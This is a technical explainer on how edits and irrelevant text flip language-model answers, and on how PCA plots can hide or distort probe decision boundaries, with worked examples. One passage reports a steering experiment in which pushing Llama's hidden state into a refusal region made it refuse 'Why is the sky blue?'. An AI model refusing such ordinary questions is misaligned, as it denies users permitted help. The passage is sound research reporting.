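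A flip can correct a prediction as well as make it wrong. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B that changed nearly the same share of predictions on a set of mathematics problems. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

One of Felicio's results also applies to edited inputs. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the tokens' probabilities. If the top token changes, total variation must be at least half the original gap between the top two probabilities. In the swan question, if options A and B share all the probability, a margin of 1.1 gives them 75% and 25%, so any edit that flips the answer must produce a total variation of at least 0.25. The proof only compares two sets of probabilities, so it holds whether a typo or a change in the weights produced the difference.

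The formula for the flip rate is less likely to hold for the model's own boundaries, because an edit can shift most margins in the same direction. If the edit lowers every margin, the flip rate is twice what the formula predicts.

### Irrelevant text shifts the margin in one direction

*When Irrelevant Text Matters* found such a one-sided push in August 2026. The study asked four open models yes-or-no questions about images, with and without a random sentence from Wikipedia. It defines the margin m as log P(Yes) − log P(No), so a positive margin means "Yes". Across questions, the margin with the extra sentence was close to a straight-line function of the margin without it:

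new margin ≈ a·m + b

The new margin is zero when the clean margin m equals −b/a. The models still switch answers where "Yes" and "No" tie, but a "Yes" answer now stays "Yes" only if m is above −b/a.

With a = 0.8 and b = −0.6, the threshold moves from 0 to 0.6/0.8 = 0.75:

| Clean margin | New margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.8 | Stays "Yes" |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | Stays "Yes" |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | Flips to "No" |
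| −0.5 | −1.0 | Stays "No" |

Every "Yes" answer with a clean margin between 0 and 0.75 flips, and none of the "No" answers do. The largest margin changes the most, by 1.2, but it starts too far from zero to change sign.

The intercept b moves the threshold, and a determines how far a given b moves it. If b were zero, multiplying by a would shrink every margin without changing its sign, so no answer would flip. The study's results for LLaVA-1.5-7B show this on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the picture. The extra sentence came before or after the question, with neutral wording or with the introduction "The following caption is possibly related to the image".

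| Extra sentence | a | b | New threshold (−b/a) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After question, "possibly related" | 0.554 | −1.046 | 1.89 | 16.5% |
| After question, neutral | 0.706 | −1.243 | 1.76 | 14.5% |
| Before question, "possibly related" | 0.726 | −0.041 | 0.06 | 3.7% |
| Before question, neutral | 0.755 | 0.084 | −0.11 | 3.7% |

Text before the question shrank the margins almost as much as neutral text after it did, but it barely moved the threshold and flipped far fewer answers. In the study's main results, the flip rate is only 2.3% for what appears to be the same condition as the first row, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact rates. The introduction caused much of the effect on its own, flipping 13.5% of answers even with no sentence after it.

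On another benchmark, MME, the "possibly related" sentence flipped 42.0% of Qwen2-VL-7B's answers and lowered its share of "Yes" answers by 41.7 points, so nearly all the flips went from "Yes" to "No", as a negative b predicts.

A straight line could arise from the way attention works. Attention gives the tokens shares that add up to 1, so new text takes some of the share that the image and question had. If the originals keep a share λ, and the rest of the network responds roughly in proportion, then

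new margin ≈ λ·m + (1 − λ)·m_c

where m_c is the contribution of the extra text. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.6, λ is 0.8 and m_c is −3, so the extra text pulls strongly towards "No". The study offers this as a reason to expect a straight line, and doesn't claim to have shown that attention causes the shift.

To test whether the shift was predictable, the study fitted a and b on some questions and used them to undo the shift on others, with the corrected margin (new margin − b)/a. On POPE, this cut the flips from 16.6% to 6.1%. With the values fitted on POPE, flips on MME fell from 30.4% to 12.8%. Because a is positive, the corrected margin is above zero exactly when the new margin is above b, so for yes-or-no answers the correction only moves the threshold from 0 to b. The remaining flips come from questions that don't lie on the fitted line.

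The line also fitted multiple-choice questions, with R² typically between 0.73 and 0.94, though the fitted line changed with the model, the task and the kind of text. The study didn't test typos or paraphrases, which could shift the margins of different questions in different directions. If they do, Felicio's formula might describe the new margins better than the line does. Plotting the new margins against the clean ones would show which fits better.

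### Boundaries between whole answers

Many answers have more than one token, and the logits after the prompt then settle only the first. Liang and colleagues extend the output boundary to complete outputs. The probability of an output y for a prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. A prompt is on the boundary if two different outputs are equally likely and no other output is more likely. To measure how close a prompt is to the boundary, they define a decision potential:

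Φ(x) = (log P(y₁|x) − log P(y₂|x))²

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two most likely outputs. If their probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20, the difference between their logs is 0.41 and the potential is 0.16. The potential is zero when the two outputs are equally likely.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real model. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that writes up to 32,768 tokens has about 10^169,790 possible outputs. Liang and colleagues instead sample K outputs and use the two most likely ones in the sample. The estimate is exact if the sample contains the two most likely outputs overall. This is plausible for short answers but less so for long texts, where every individual output has a tiny probability.

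The method's published accuracy is too low to locate a tie reliably. Estimates from 10,000 samples were within 64 of estimates from 20,000 samples for about 90% of inputs. Because the potential is the square of the log of the two outputs' probability ratio, an error of 64 at a true tie would make one output look e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely as the other. Liang and colleagues used the method to compare models before and after safety training and after attempts to make them forget a text, but they didn't compare clean and edited prompts.

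Models often generate text greedily, taking the most likely token at each step, which doesn't always produce the most likely output. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.6 and "A" 0.4, and "The" has two equally likely continuations while "A" has only one. The greedy output starts with "The" and has a probability of 0.3, but the most likely output starts with "A" and has a probability of 0.4. This is a problem when the method is used to study output flips, because the sequence boundary, where the most likely output changes, can be in a different place from the boundary where the greedy output changes.

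The two most likely outputs may also be the same answer in different words. For example, "Cygnet" and "A cygnet" can tie even when the answer is not in doubt. Liang and colleagues argue that such outputs occupy neighbouring regions, and discuss filtering them out. A researcher counting wrong answers would need to add up the probabilities of equivalent outputs before looking for ties.

### Stable regions and their edges

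At earlier layers, evidence for boundaries comes from the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found in 2024 by gradually changing one prompt's hidden state into another's. To compare pairs of prompts, they divided how far the output had moved at each point by how far it moved in total, so every curve runs from 0 to 1. The curve is nearly a straight line when both prompts are in the same region and a step when they are in different regions.

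For three pairs of prompts with different continuations, they also tracked the logit gap between the two prompts' top predictions, and the gap followed much the same curve. In these examples, the edge of a region was close to the place where one prediction overtook the other. This may not hold for other pairs, particularly if the two prompts share a top prediction.

The regions were larger than the smallest pieces into which a network divides its input. Gates in the feed-forward layers separate these pieces by switching on or off, and each switch slightly changes how the network responds. Moving from one prompt to an unrelated one flipped hundreds or thousands of gates but usually crossed only one visible edge. The edges were less sharp when the researchers intervened at layer 7 instead of layer 1.

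*Activation plateaus*, a post from October 2025, again describes interpolations between inputs in which little changes downstream until a sudden shift near the middle. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) found that artificial states, unlike real ones, did not have flat regions around them. It built the artificial states from features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to describe each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set.

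In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared how far they had to rotate a hidden state in different directions to reach an edge. Some directions came from pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and others from concepts such as wealth. A mixture of two such directions had to go further than either alone. They described the edge with the equation

x^p + y^p = 1

where x and y are the pushes along the two directions, each divided by the push that reaches the edge on its own. With p = 2, the edge is a circle and mixtures have no disadvantage. For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.4, which means that an even mixture needs a push about 6% larger. Across the six models, p was around 2.3 for directions of this kind, and about 2 for random directions and principal components. The difference is small but consistent, and it suggests that the network responds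 more to directions that correspond to concepts.

In October 2026, Finlayson and colleagues measured the barriers between pairs of real hidden states in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They moved a state along a circle through both points and calculated how much the next few layers stretched each part of the path. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of 0.938 to 0.996. Their artificial states all lay in a single low-stretch region, whereas those in the GPT-2 study had no flat surroundings, possibly because the two studies built them differently.

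They then tested whether moving a state into another region changes what the model does. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals and compliant replies fell into different regions. When they pushed the state of the reply's first token into the refusal region, the model refused to answer "Why is the sky blue?". One prompt is weak evidence, and a large push towards refusal might have had the same effect even if there were no separate regions.

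A second experiment, on language, provides stronger evidence. Adding a fixed vector to the hidden states of English text often made Llama 3.1 8B continue in Chinese. Finlayson and colleagues first used the best single strength for all tokens, then chose a strength for each token that moved its state to the least-stretched point of the Chinese region. Choosing per token reduced the share of next tokens that were not Chinese from 8.2% to 6.6% on text from a different source than the tuning data, and from 11.2% to 10.6% on similar text. The best possible strength for each token would have reduced it to about 4% in both cases. Aiming for the middle of a region therefore helps, but much of the remaining failure must have other causes.

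None of these studies traces how a typo or a rewording moves the hidden state. A researcher could do this by moving the last token's state from h to h′ in small steps and recording both the answer margin and the movement of the final state. If the margin changes sign where the final state jumps sharply, the edit has moved the state across a region boundary. If it changes sign where the final state barely moves, the two answers were nearly tied inside one region, and a small shift was enough to reverse them.

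## What PCA keeps and what it discards

Hidden states can have thousands of dimensions, so researchers often plot them in two to see where an edit moves them. They commonly choose the two directions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of hidden states varies most. If an edited state lands among the states of another class in the plot, it appears to have crossed a decision boundary, and if it barely moves, it appears stable. Either impression can be wrong, because the directions of greatest variation need not be the ones that separate the classes.

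### From thousands of dimensions to two

PCA starts from n hidden states recorded at one layer and token position:

1. Subtract the average state, h̄, from each of them.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σ (h − h̄)(h − h̄)ᵀ, where the sum runs over all n states. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries measure how far each pair of coordinates varies together.
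3. Find the eigenvectors of C, which are the unit vectors v for which Cv = λv. They are at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance of the states along its v. In order of eigenvalue, largest first, these vectors are the principal components.
4. Put the first k components in the columns of a matrix V and project each state with z = Vᵀ(h − h̄). With k = 2, z is a point in a flat plot.
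5. Divide the sum of the k kept eigenvalues by the sum of all the eigenvalues to get the explained variance.

*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) explains that no linear projection to k dimensions keeps more of the variance than PCA or reconstructs the data with a smaller squared error. PCA works the same way in neuroscience, where a few components often capture much of the variance in recordings of many neurons, according to the tutorial *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025).

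The four states (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) have an average of (0, 0) and a covariance matrix with 2.5 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere. The first principal component points along (1, 1) and has a variance of 4.5. The second points along (1, −1) and has a variance of 0.5, so the first explains 90% of the variance. Projecting onto the first component alone puts (2, 1) and (1, 2) at the same point, 2.12, and the other two states at −2.12.

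PCA doesn't use class labels, so it produces the same one-dimensional plot however the states are classified. If the class depends on whether a state's two numbers add up to more than zero, the plot separates the classes perfectly. If it depends on whether the first number is larger than the second, each of the two plotted points represents one state from each class.

Classes often show up in PCA plots because a difference between classes is a source of variance. The oldest two-dimensional PCA plot that de Bodt and colleagues could find, from 1960, shows shell measurements of 48 turtles. Females of that species are larger than males, so a component that follows size also helps to tell the sexes apart.

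### When a boundary survives the projection

To see what a projection does to a probe boundary, split the probe's weight vector w into a part inside the kept components and a part outside them:

w = VVᵀw + w_out

A hidden state splits in the same way, into h = h̄ + Vz + r, where r is everything the projection discards. In the score w · h + b, the products of kept and discarded parts vanish because the two are at right angles. This leaves

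s = (w · h̄ + b) + (Vᵀw) · z + w_out · r

The first term is the same for every state, the second depends only on the state's position in the plot, and the third is not shown in the plot. If w_out is zero, the probe boundary is a straight line in the plot and every state appears on its correct side. Otherwise, two states at the same point in the plot can have scores of opposite sign.

The retained share measures how much of w the projection keeps:

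retained share = ||Vᵀw||² / ||w||²

The retained share runs from 0 to 1. In the four-state example, with only the first component kept, it is 0.98 for a probe with w = (3, 4) and 0 for a probe with w = (1, −1). In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a randomly chosen w has an average retained share of 2/4,096, or about 0.05%, in any two-dimensional plot.

This formula describes how the probe weighs the hidden states. It doesn't include explained variance, which measures how the states spread out.

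The retained share also limits how much of an edit's effect can be missing from the plot. Let δ_out be the part of the displacement h′ − h that the projection discards. It changes the signed distance by at most √(1 − retained share) times the length of δ_out. The factor is 0.14 for a retained share of 0.98 and 0.71 for a share of 0.5.

Some PCA plots include a straight line between the classes, which can come from either of two calculations. One sets r to zero in the formula for s and draws the line where the result is zero. This line is a slice, where the probe boundary cuts the plotted plane. Most real states lie off that plane, so the slice can put them on the wrong side. The other trains a new classifier on the plotted points alone. This refit shows how well a line can divide those points, but it is a different probe from the original. Its retained share is exactly 1 because it uses only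 the plotted dimensions.

### A boundary that disappears from the plot

Suppose hidden states have three uncorrelated coordinates and belong to two classes of equal size. Within each class, the coordinates have variances 100, 25 and 0.04. The class means are equal on the first two coordinates and are +1 and −1 on the third.

The variance along the third coordinate is 1.04, of which 0.04 comes from the spread within the classes and 1 from the gap between them. The total variance over all three coordinates is 126.04. The principal components are the coordinate axes, and the first two explain 125/126.04, or 99.2%, of the variance. A researcher who kept only enough components to explain 99% of the variance would discard the third.

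The plot of the first two components is a single cloud with the two classes thoroughly mixed. Any line drawn through it classifies about half the states correctly, no better than guessing. But a probe with w = (0, 0, 1) and b = 0 is almost never wrong. Within each class, the third coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the boundary is five standard deviations from each class average. If the distribution is normal, about one state in 3.5 million falls on the wrong side.

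The plot retains none of the probe's direction. The whole plotted plane lies within the decision boundary, so every point on it has a probe score of zero and there is no boundary line to draw.

Now apply two edits to a state at the average of the positive class, (0, 0, 1):

| Displacement | Movement in the plot | Probe score, clean | Probe score, edited | Crossing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 0, 0) | 12 | 1 | 1 | No |
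| (0, 0, −1.8) | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | Yes |

Two randomly chosen states are typically about 16 apart in the plot. The first edit moves the state three-quarters of that distance without changing its class. The second edit is less than a sixth as long and moves the state across the boundary, but the state's point in the plot does not move.

This example is extreme, but the way good classifiers work makes milder versions likely. Marks and Tegmark use a standard result for two classes with normal distributions and the same covariance matrix Σ within each class. The best linear classifier is then

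w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the classifier's weight on each coordinate is the gap between the class averages divided by the variance within the classes. If the class averages in the example also differed by 2 on the first coordinate, its weight would be 2/100 = 0.02, while the weight of the third coordinate would be 2/0.04 = 50. PCA ranks directions by their variance, so it can rank a direction low even when the classifier gives it a large weight. Chang (1983) proved in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture* that keeping the components with the largest eigenvalues before looking for clusters isn't justified in general.

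### Settling the scale first

PCA compares variances, so its result can depend on the units of each coordinate. *Seven confluence principles*, a study of methods for assigning electric charges to atoms, gives the example of replacing a variable C with D = 2C. This changes the components if PCA uses the covariance matrix, but not if it uses the correlation matrix, because using the correlation matrix is equivalent to first rescaling every variable to a standard deviation of 1.

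In the three-coordinate example, this rescaling gives every coordinate a variance of 1. The three eigenvalues are then equal, so any two perpendicular directions are equally good as the first two components. Which plane the plot shows depends on sampling noise. The probe's retained share would average two-thirds over random planes, but it could be anything from 0 to 1.

Rescaling can change the retained share even if the plot keeps the same two axes. For example, if a probe has w = (0.1, 0, 1) and the plot shows the first two coordinates, the retained share is 0.01/1.01, or 1%. If the first coordinate is then divided by its standard deviation of 10, and the third by its standard deviation of 1.02, the weights (1, 0, 1.02) give every input the same score and classification as before, but the retained share is 49%.

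A retained share means little unless the probe and PCA use the same scale. If the probe was trained on rescaled states and PCA used the raw ones, dividing each probe weight by its coordinate's standard deviation converts the probe to raw units.

The share of variance that the first principal component explains can depend heavily on the layer and on normalisation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this share in Pythia-160M, a small open model, using 65,705 hidden states from 88 articles. It was 5% for the input embeddings, 93% after layer 4 and 64% after the last layer. The final normalisation before the logits cut the last figure to 6%. In untrained copies of the model, the share stayed at about 4% to 5% throughout.

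A plot of the middle layers would thus mostly show each state's position along one direction, which may reflect the states' length more than their content. The second component at layer 4 explains only 0.7% of the variance, so even a large difference between classes along it could be too small to see in the plot.

### Features that carry little variance

The three-coordinate example matters in practice because neural networks don't always represent the features they use with similar strength. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks to compute two features at once from 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1. The trained networks computed both without error on examples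 not seen in training.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the layer just before the output, where the network has to do the same kind of linear classification for each feature. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in this layer and the hard one for about 5%. In a plot of the first two components, the states formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature was not visible. Someone looking only at the plot would conclude that the network computed a single simple feature.

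The discarded components affected the output. When the researchers kept only two components of one network's states, its accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Training a network on additional easy features pushed the hard feature into still later components. Removing the top components, rather than keeping only those, preserved the hard feature better.

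The 2024 experiments also included a test that resembles an edit, in which the researchers added multiples of each feature's difference of means to the hidden states. Pushing the states along the hard feature's direction flipped the hard label without changing the easy one, except when the push was extremely large. Flipping the hard label took much smaller pushes than flipping the easy one.

If two classes are equally common and their averages are a distance d apart, the gap contributes d²/4 to the variance. A gap that contributes ten times as much variance is therefore about 3.2 times as wide. Flipping the feature that the plot doesn't show should then take a displacement only about a third as long as flipping the one it shows.

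The gap had several causes. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to take up more variance. Training on the complicated feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Networks can also represent a complicated feature in more ways, so its variance can be spread over several directions.

Features present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Part of the difference comes from frequency alone, because a feature that shifts the hidden state by a distance d in a share p of examples contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance, which is 0.09d² at 10% and 0.25d² at 50%.

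These were toy networks, and the pattern isn't universal. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, generally gave more variance to simpler features near the output, but in their earlier encoder stage, features of sentence structure often dominated. One type of image network gave the most variance to shape, the feature that was hardest for it to learn. So a researcher can't assume that a PCA plot shows the easy features and hides the hard ones, because which features it hides depends on training details that are usually unknown.

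There is similar evidence from language models. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on facts about disguised famous people in six successive stages. A linear probe distinguished people introduced in the first stage from those introduced in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people the probe had not been trained on. But in a version with two stages, the top principal components explained less than 10% of the variance and did not separate the stages.

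The first two components of a PCA on the six average states, one per stage, explained 82% of the variance among the averages but only 1.13% of the variance among individual states. A plot of the averages shows a tidy sequence of stages, even though the individual states overlap heavily. Readers can't interpret an explained variance without knowing whether it refers to single inputs or to averages.

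*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) shows that PCA doesn't reliably put the relevant feature in the first component, even in a favourable set-up. Schouten and Bloem used pairs of texts, one asserting and one denying the same thing, and recorded Llama-2-7B's hidden states at the closing full stop. Subtracting one state in each pair from the other removes much of what the two have in common, such as the topic. They then ran PCA on these differences, and the table shows how accurately each resulting direction separated the two classes on its own.

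| Dataset | First component | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish translations | 99% | 51% | 56% | 58% |
| City locations | 51% | 97% | 58% | 46% |
| Amazon reviews | 53% | 92% | 49% | 54% |
| Number comparisons | 56% | 52% | 56% | 94% |

In each dataset, one principal component separated the classes accurately, but it ranked first, second or fourth depending on the dataset. It ranked fourth for the number comparisons, so neither axis of a two-dimensional PCA plot would separate those classes. At the preceding token, where the two texts in a pair differ, the first component was at least 94% accurate on all four datasets.

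Schouten and Bloem also measured the square root of the retained share for probes trained without labels. The usual training objective for these probes rewards both consistent answers to the two texts in a pair and confident answers. On film reviews, probes trained only for consistency had almost none of their direction in the top components. Probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine above 0.5 with the first component, which corresponds to a retained share of at least a quarter. Whether a boundary appears in a PCA plot can therefore depend on the probe's training objective.

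### What PCA is good for

Despite these problems, researchers have good reasons to use PCA. It needs no labels, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it as fast, stable and scalable. But PCA does worse than most alternatives on benchmarks that test whether a method can detect a concept in hidden states or use it to change a model's behaviour. It generally lags behind simple methods that use labels.

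PCA is better suited to exploration. De Bodt and colleagues compare low-dimensional plots to microscopes and telescopes because they can reveal things nobody was looking for. They have used such plots to find groups of retracted papers in collections of abstracts, and they cite other work that found mislabelled or duplicated data. They see a plot as a source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test in some other way.

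PCA can also remove noise before further analysis, usually by keeping 10 to 100 components. Discarding directions with little variance is a reasonable default because most of them may not matter. Lampinen and colleagues point out that in the networks with one easy and one hard feature, only two dimensions of the last layer could affect the two outputs. Giving every direction equal weight would remove the bias towards high-variance directions but introduce a bias towards noise.

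Whether such a reduction is safe depends on the probe. Yao and colleagues trained difference-of-means probes on the first 64 components and on full hidden states, and found almost no difference in AUROC. This is good evidence that the reduction is safe for those probes. Their explanation is weaker. They argue that little is lost because the 64th component explains well below 1% of the variance, but the discarded component in the three-coordinate example explains 0.8% and contains the whole boundary. They also used the 64 components for logistic regression and hinge-loss probes, which can put much more weight on low-variance directions than difference-of-means probes do.

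A direction's variance can also be a poor guide to how much it affects the model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that split the vector for a concept into two components and intervened on each. The component with the smaller variance had the larger effect on the model's output.

### Why true and false statements separated

The best-known success of PCA plots in this area comes from Marks and Tegmark, who plotted hidden states of true and false statements in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Among the simple statements they wrote for the study, true and false ones formed visibly separate groups in the first two components. The first component computed from statements about cities also separated true from false statements in other datasets, including some that other researchers had collected. PCA doesn't use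 the labels, so it couldn't have produced the separation by fitting them.

The separation depended on careful preparation of the data. Every statement in a dataset followed the same template, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", so topic and sentence structure varied little. In the three-coordinate example, this is like reducing the first two variances from 100 and 25 to 0.5 and 0.25. The class coordinate, whose variance is still 1.04, then becomes the first component and explains 58% of the variance.

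Marks and Tegmark describe what happened without such precautions:

- Statements comparing numbers used only numbers between fifty-one and ninety-nine. When the range went down to one, the top components mostly reflected the size of the numbers.
- They recorded the state at the closing full stop. At the last word, states sometimes formed clusters by that word, so statements ending in "China" grouped together whether or not they were true.
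- In the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, number comparisons grouped by surface features such as the presence of the word "eighty".

Even with curated data, true and false statements didn't always separate along the same direction. At layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations separated along a roughly perpendicular one. In that model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that smaller models may represent something like a close association between two words, which goes with truth in "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China."

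Experiments with edited inputs tend to undo this kind of curation. Edits make the wording vary more, so the first component of PCA on a mixture of clean and edited states may capture differences in wording. The direction that separates the answers can then be missing from a two-dimensional plot even if the edits haven't moved any state along it.

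## Ways a PCA plot misplaces instability

A PCA plot can mislead even when the direction that separates the answers has plenty of variance. The axes also depend on the lengths of the hidden states and on which inputs, and how many, were used in the fit. As a result, the plot can show a large shift in a state that the edit didn't change, or no shift in one that crossed a boundary.

### When an axis measures length

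PCA counts differences in both length and direction as variance. If the hidden states at one layer all point roughly the same way but differ in length, the first principal component is close to their shared direction, and a state's position along it mostly reflects its length.

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, August 2026) reports a case where the first principal component almost entirely tracked the length of the state vector. Lee gave Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, 85 statements such as "This sentence is false" and asked it to label each one coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. At layer 12, the first component of the last prompt token's states explained 92.2% of the variance and had a correlation of 0.99995 with state length. After Lee divided every state by its length, the first component explained 26.1%.

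High explained variance didn't mean the classes were easy to separate. The first two principal components explained 94.3% of the variance at layer 12 and 74.4% at layer 18, but a linear probe for coherent statements did better at layer 18, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) of 0.79 against 0.69 at layer 12. The four labels didn't form separate clusters in the plots, and the model's right and wrong answers overlapped.

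Suppose four hidden states are (100, 1), (60, 1), (100, −1) and (60, −1), and the sign of the second coordinate gives the class. The first coordinate has a variance of 400 and the second a variance of 1, so the first principal component explains 99.8% of the variance, and a plot of it shows almost exactly the states' lengths. An edit from (100, 1) to (60, 1) moves the point across the whole plot without changing the class. An edit from (100, 1) to (100, −1) changes the class, but the point stays where it is. If we first divide each state by its length, the second coordinate has nearly all the remaining variance, and the plot separates the classes.

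A jump along such an axis may have little effect on the model's output. But length did matter in Vardhan and Teja's grammar test, so the states are worth plotting with and without the rescaling.

A few very long states can dominate a plot in the same way. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) found in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* that the first token's state was far longer than the others in the middle layers of GPT-2 Large and LLaMA-7B. In LLaMA, this happened with the great majority of vocabulary tokens when they came first, so the special token that normally starts a text was not the only cause. The problem affects plots of every token in a prompt, but not plots that compare only last tokens. Ning and colleagues either left out the first token or scaled all states to length 1.

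They also needed the scaling to plot several layers together, because hidden states grow longer with depth and the later layers would otherwise have dominated the plot. In both models, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs occupied separate regions with and without the scaling, so differences in length can't fully explain that separation.

### Axes that change between plots

Researchers sometimes fit PCA separately to the clean and edited inputs and compare the plots side by side. The two plots' axes are different directions in the hidden space, so the same position in each does not represent the same state.

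The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so a second fit can return the mirror image of the first. Components with similar variances can also swap places between fits. Suppose the clean states have a variance of 10 along x and 9 along y, and an edit to some of the inputs raises the variance along y to 11. A state at (3, 0) that the edit didn't change appears at (3, 0) in the clean plot and at (0, 3) in the edited one. It seems to have moved by 4.2, which is more than the standard deviation along either axis.

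Separate PCA fits can also hide real movement. Each fit subtracts its own mean, which removes the average displacement that typos cause, such as the common shift Lee and Lee found for Korean. States could then cross a fixed probe boundary without any visible change in the plots.

Fitting PCA once, on the clean inputs, and reusing the same average h̄ and components V for the edited inputs avoids both problems. The movement in the plot is then

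z′ − z = Vᵀ(h′ − h)

If the states before and after an edit are plotted with the same PCA fit, an unchanged state stays in the same place, and any visible movement is part of a real displacement. Ning and colleagues recommend reusing a fit this way, with the same axis limits, when comparing experimental conditions.

If PCA is fitted only to the hidden states of clean inputs, the plot may leave out most of the displacement that typos cause, because clean inputs may hardly vary in that direction. A researcher can report the fraction of the displacement's length that the plot shows, ‖Vᵀ(h′ − h)‖ / ‖h′ − h‖, where h and h′ are the hidden states before and after the edit and the columns of V are the plotted components. Fitting PCA to clean and edited inputs together would capture more of the typo direction, but one axis could then mainly show the difference between misspelt and clean text.

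The same issue affects comparisons between layers. Lee fitted PCA separately at four depths and reported that the geometry "reorganized substantially" between them, but some of that change may come from each fit having its own axes. Ning and colleagues scaled the states from all layers to length 1, fitted one PCA to them, and could then follow a steady progression from layer to layer. A shared fit makes sense here because every layer adds its output to the same running vector.

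### Too few prompts

PCA estimates its directions from a sample, and in a space with thousands of dimensions the estimate can be far off. A standard result from random matrix theory gives the size of the error in a simple case. Suppose the hidden states have a variance of 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + θ. Let d be the number of dimensions, n the number of prompts and γ = d/n. When d and n are both large, the squared cosine between the true direction and the first component that PCA finds is about

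(1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ)

This holds if θ is greater than √γ. If θ is smaller, the first component is nearly orthogonal to the true direction.

With 200 prompts and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, γ is about 20.5. For a direction with 11 times the variance of the noise, θ = 10, and the formula gives a squared cosine of 0.795/3.05, or about 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of 59 degrees. The table shows how this changes with the number of prompts. Its last column gives the minimum variance a direction needs for PCA to detect it, as a multiple of the noise variance.

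| Prompts | Squared cosine (θ = 10) | Angle from true direction | Smallest detectable variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 70° | 7.4 |
| 200 | 0.26 | 59° | 5.5 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 45° | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 34° | 3.0 |
| 4,096 | 0.90 | 18° | 2.0 |

If a probe's weight vector pointed exactly along the true direction, the first component from 200 prompts would retain only 26% of it. This loss is hard to detect from the PCA variances because pure noise would produce a similar first component. In the sample, the first component's variance would be about (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ), or 33.5 times the noise variance, although the true figure is 11. With pure noise, it would be about (1 + √γ)², or 30.5.

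New inputs tend to fall closer to the middle of the plot than the inputs used to fit PCA, because fresh states from the same distribution have a variance of only 1 + 10 × 0.26, or 3.6, along the estimated component. If a researcher fits PCA to 200 clean prompts and then projects edited versions of other prompts, the edited states would bunch together even if the edits had no effect. Projecting some clean prompts that were not in the fit shows how much of the bunching is unrelated to the edits.

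The formula assumes equal noise in every direction, which real hidden states don't have, so it is only a rough guide. Lee's study had 85 prompts and 2,560 dimensions, so γ is about 30. The first component at layer 12 was so dominant that it is hardly in doubt, but the weaker components are less certain. The prompts also came in 17 families of five related statements, so they contain less independent information than 85 unrelated prompts would.

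A more direct check is to split the questions randomly into two halves, fit PCA to each, and compute the absolute cosine between the two first components. In the example with 200 prompts, each half has 100, and the cosine would be only about 0.12. We can't use a component that changes this much between halves to tell where an edit moved a state.

### Arches that come from smooth data

When the plotted states form a sequence, PCA can draw an orderly curve through random data. A random walk is a path in which each point equals the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a long walk in a space with many more dimensions than the walk has steps. The share of variance explained by the k-th component is

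6 / (π²k²)

In PCA of a high-dimensional random walk, the first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. After t of n steps, the walk's position along the k-th component is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Since cos(2x) = 2cos²(x) − 1, plotting the second coordinate against the first gives a smooth parabolic arch, whatever the random steps were. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves matched the formula closely.

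The pattern arises because nearby points on the walk share most of their steps, so the largest variations are slow drifts over the whole walk. Faster variations contribute less variance.

A token's hidden state also follows a path of this kind, since each layer adds something to it. With 28 layers and 2,048 dimensions, the path has far more dimensions than steps. The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* describes plots of such paths that people had interpreted as showing two behaviours, one that develops steadily with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers and fades. A random walk produces the same picture. The post's simulated walk looked random in 5 dimensions, but in 500 it seemed to move steadily from one side of the plot to the other.

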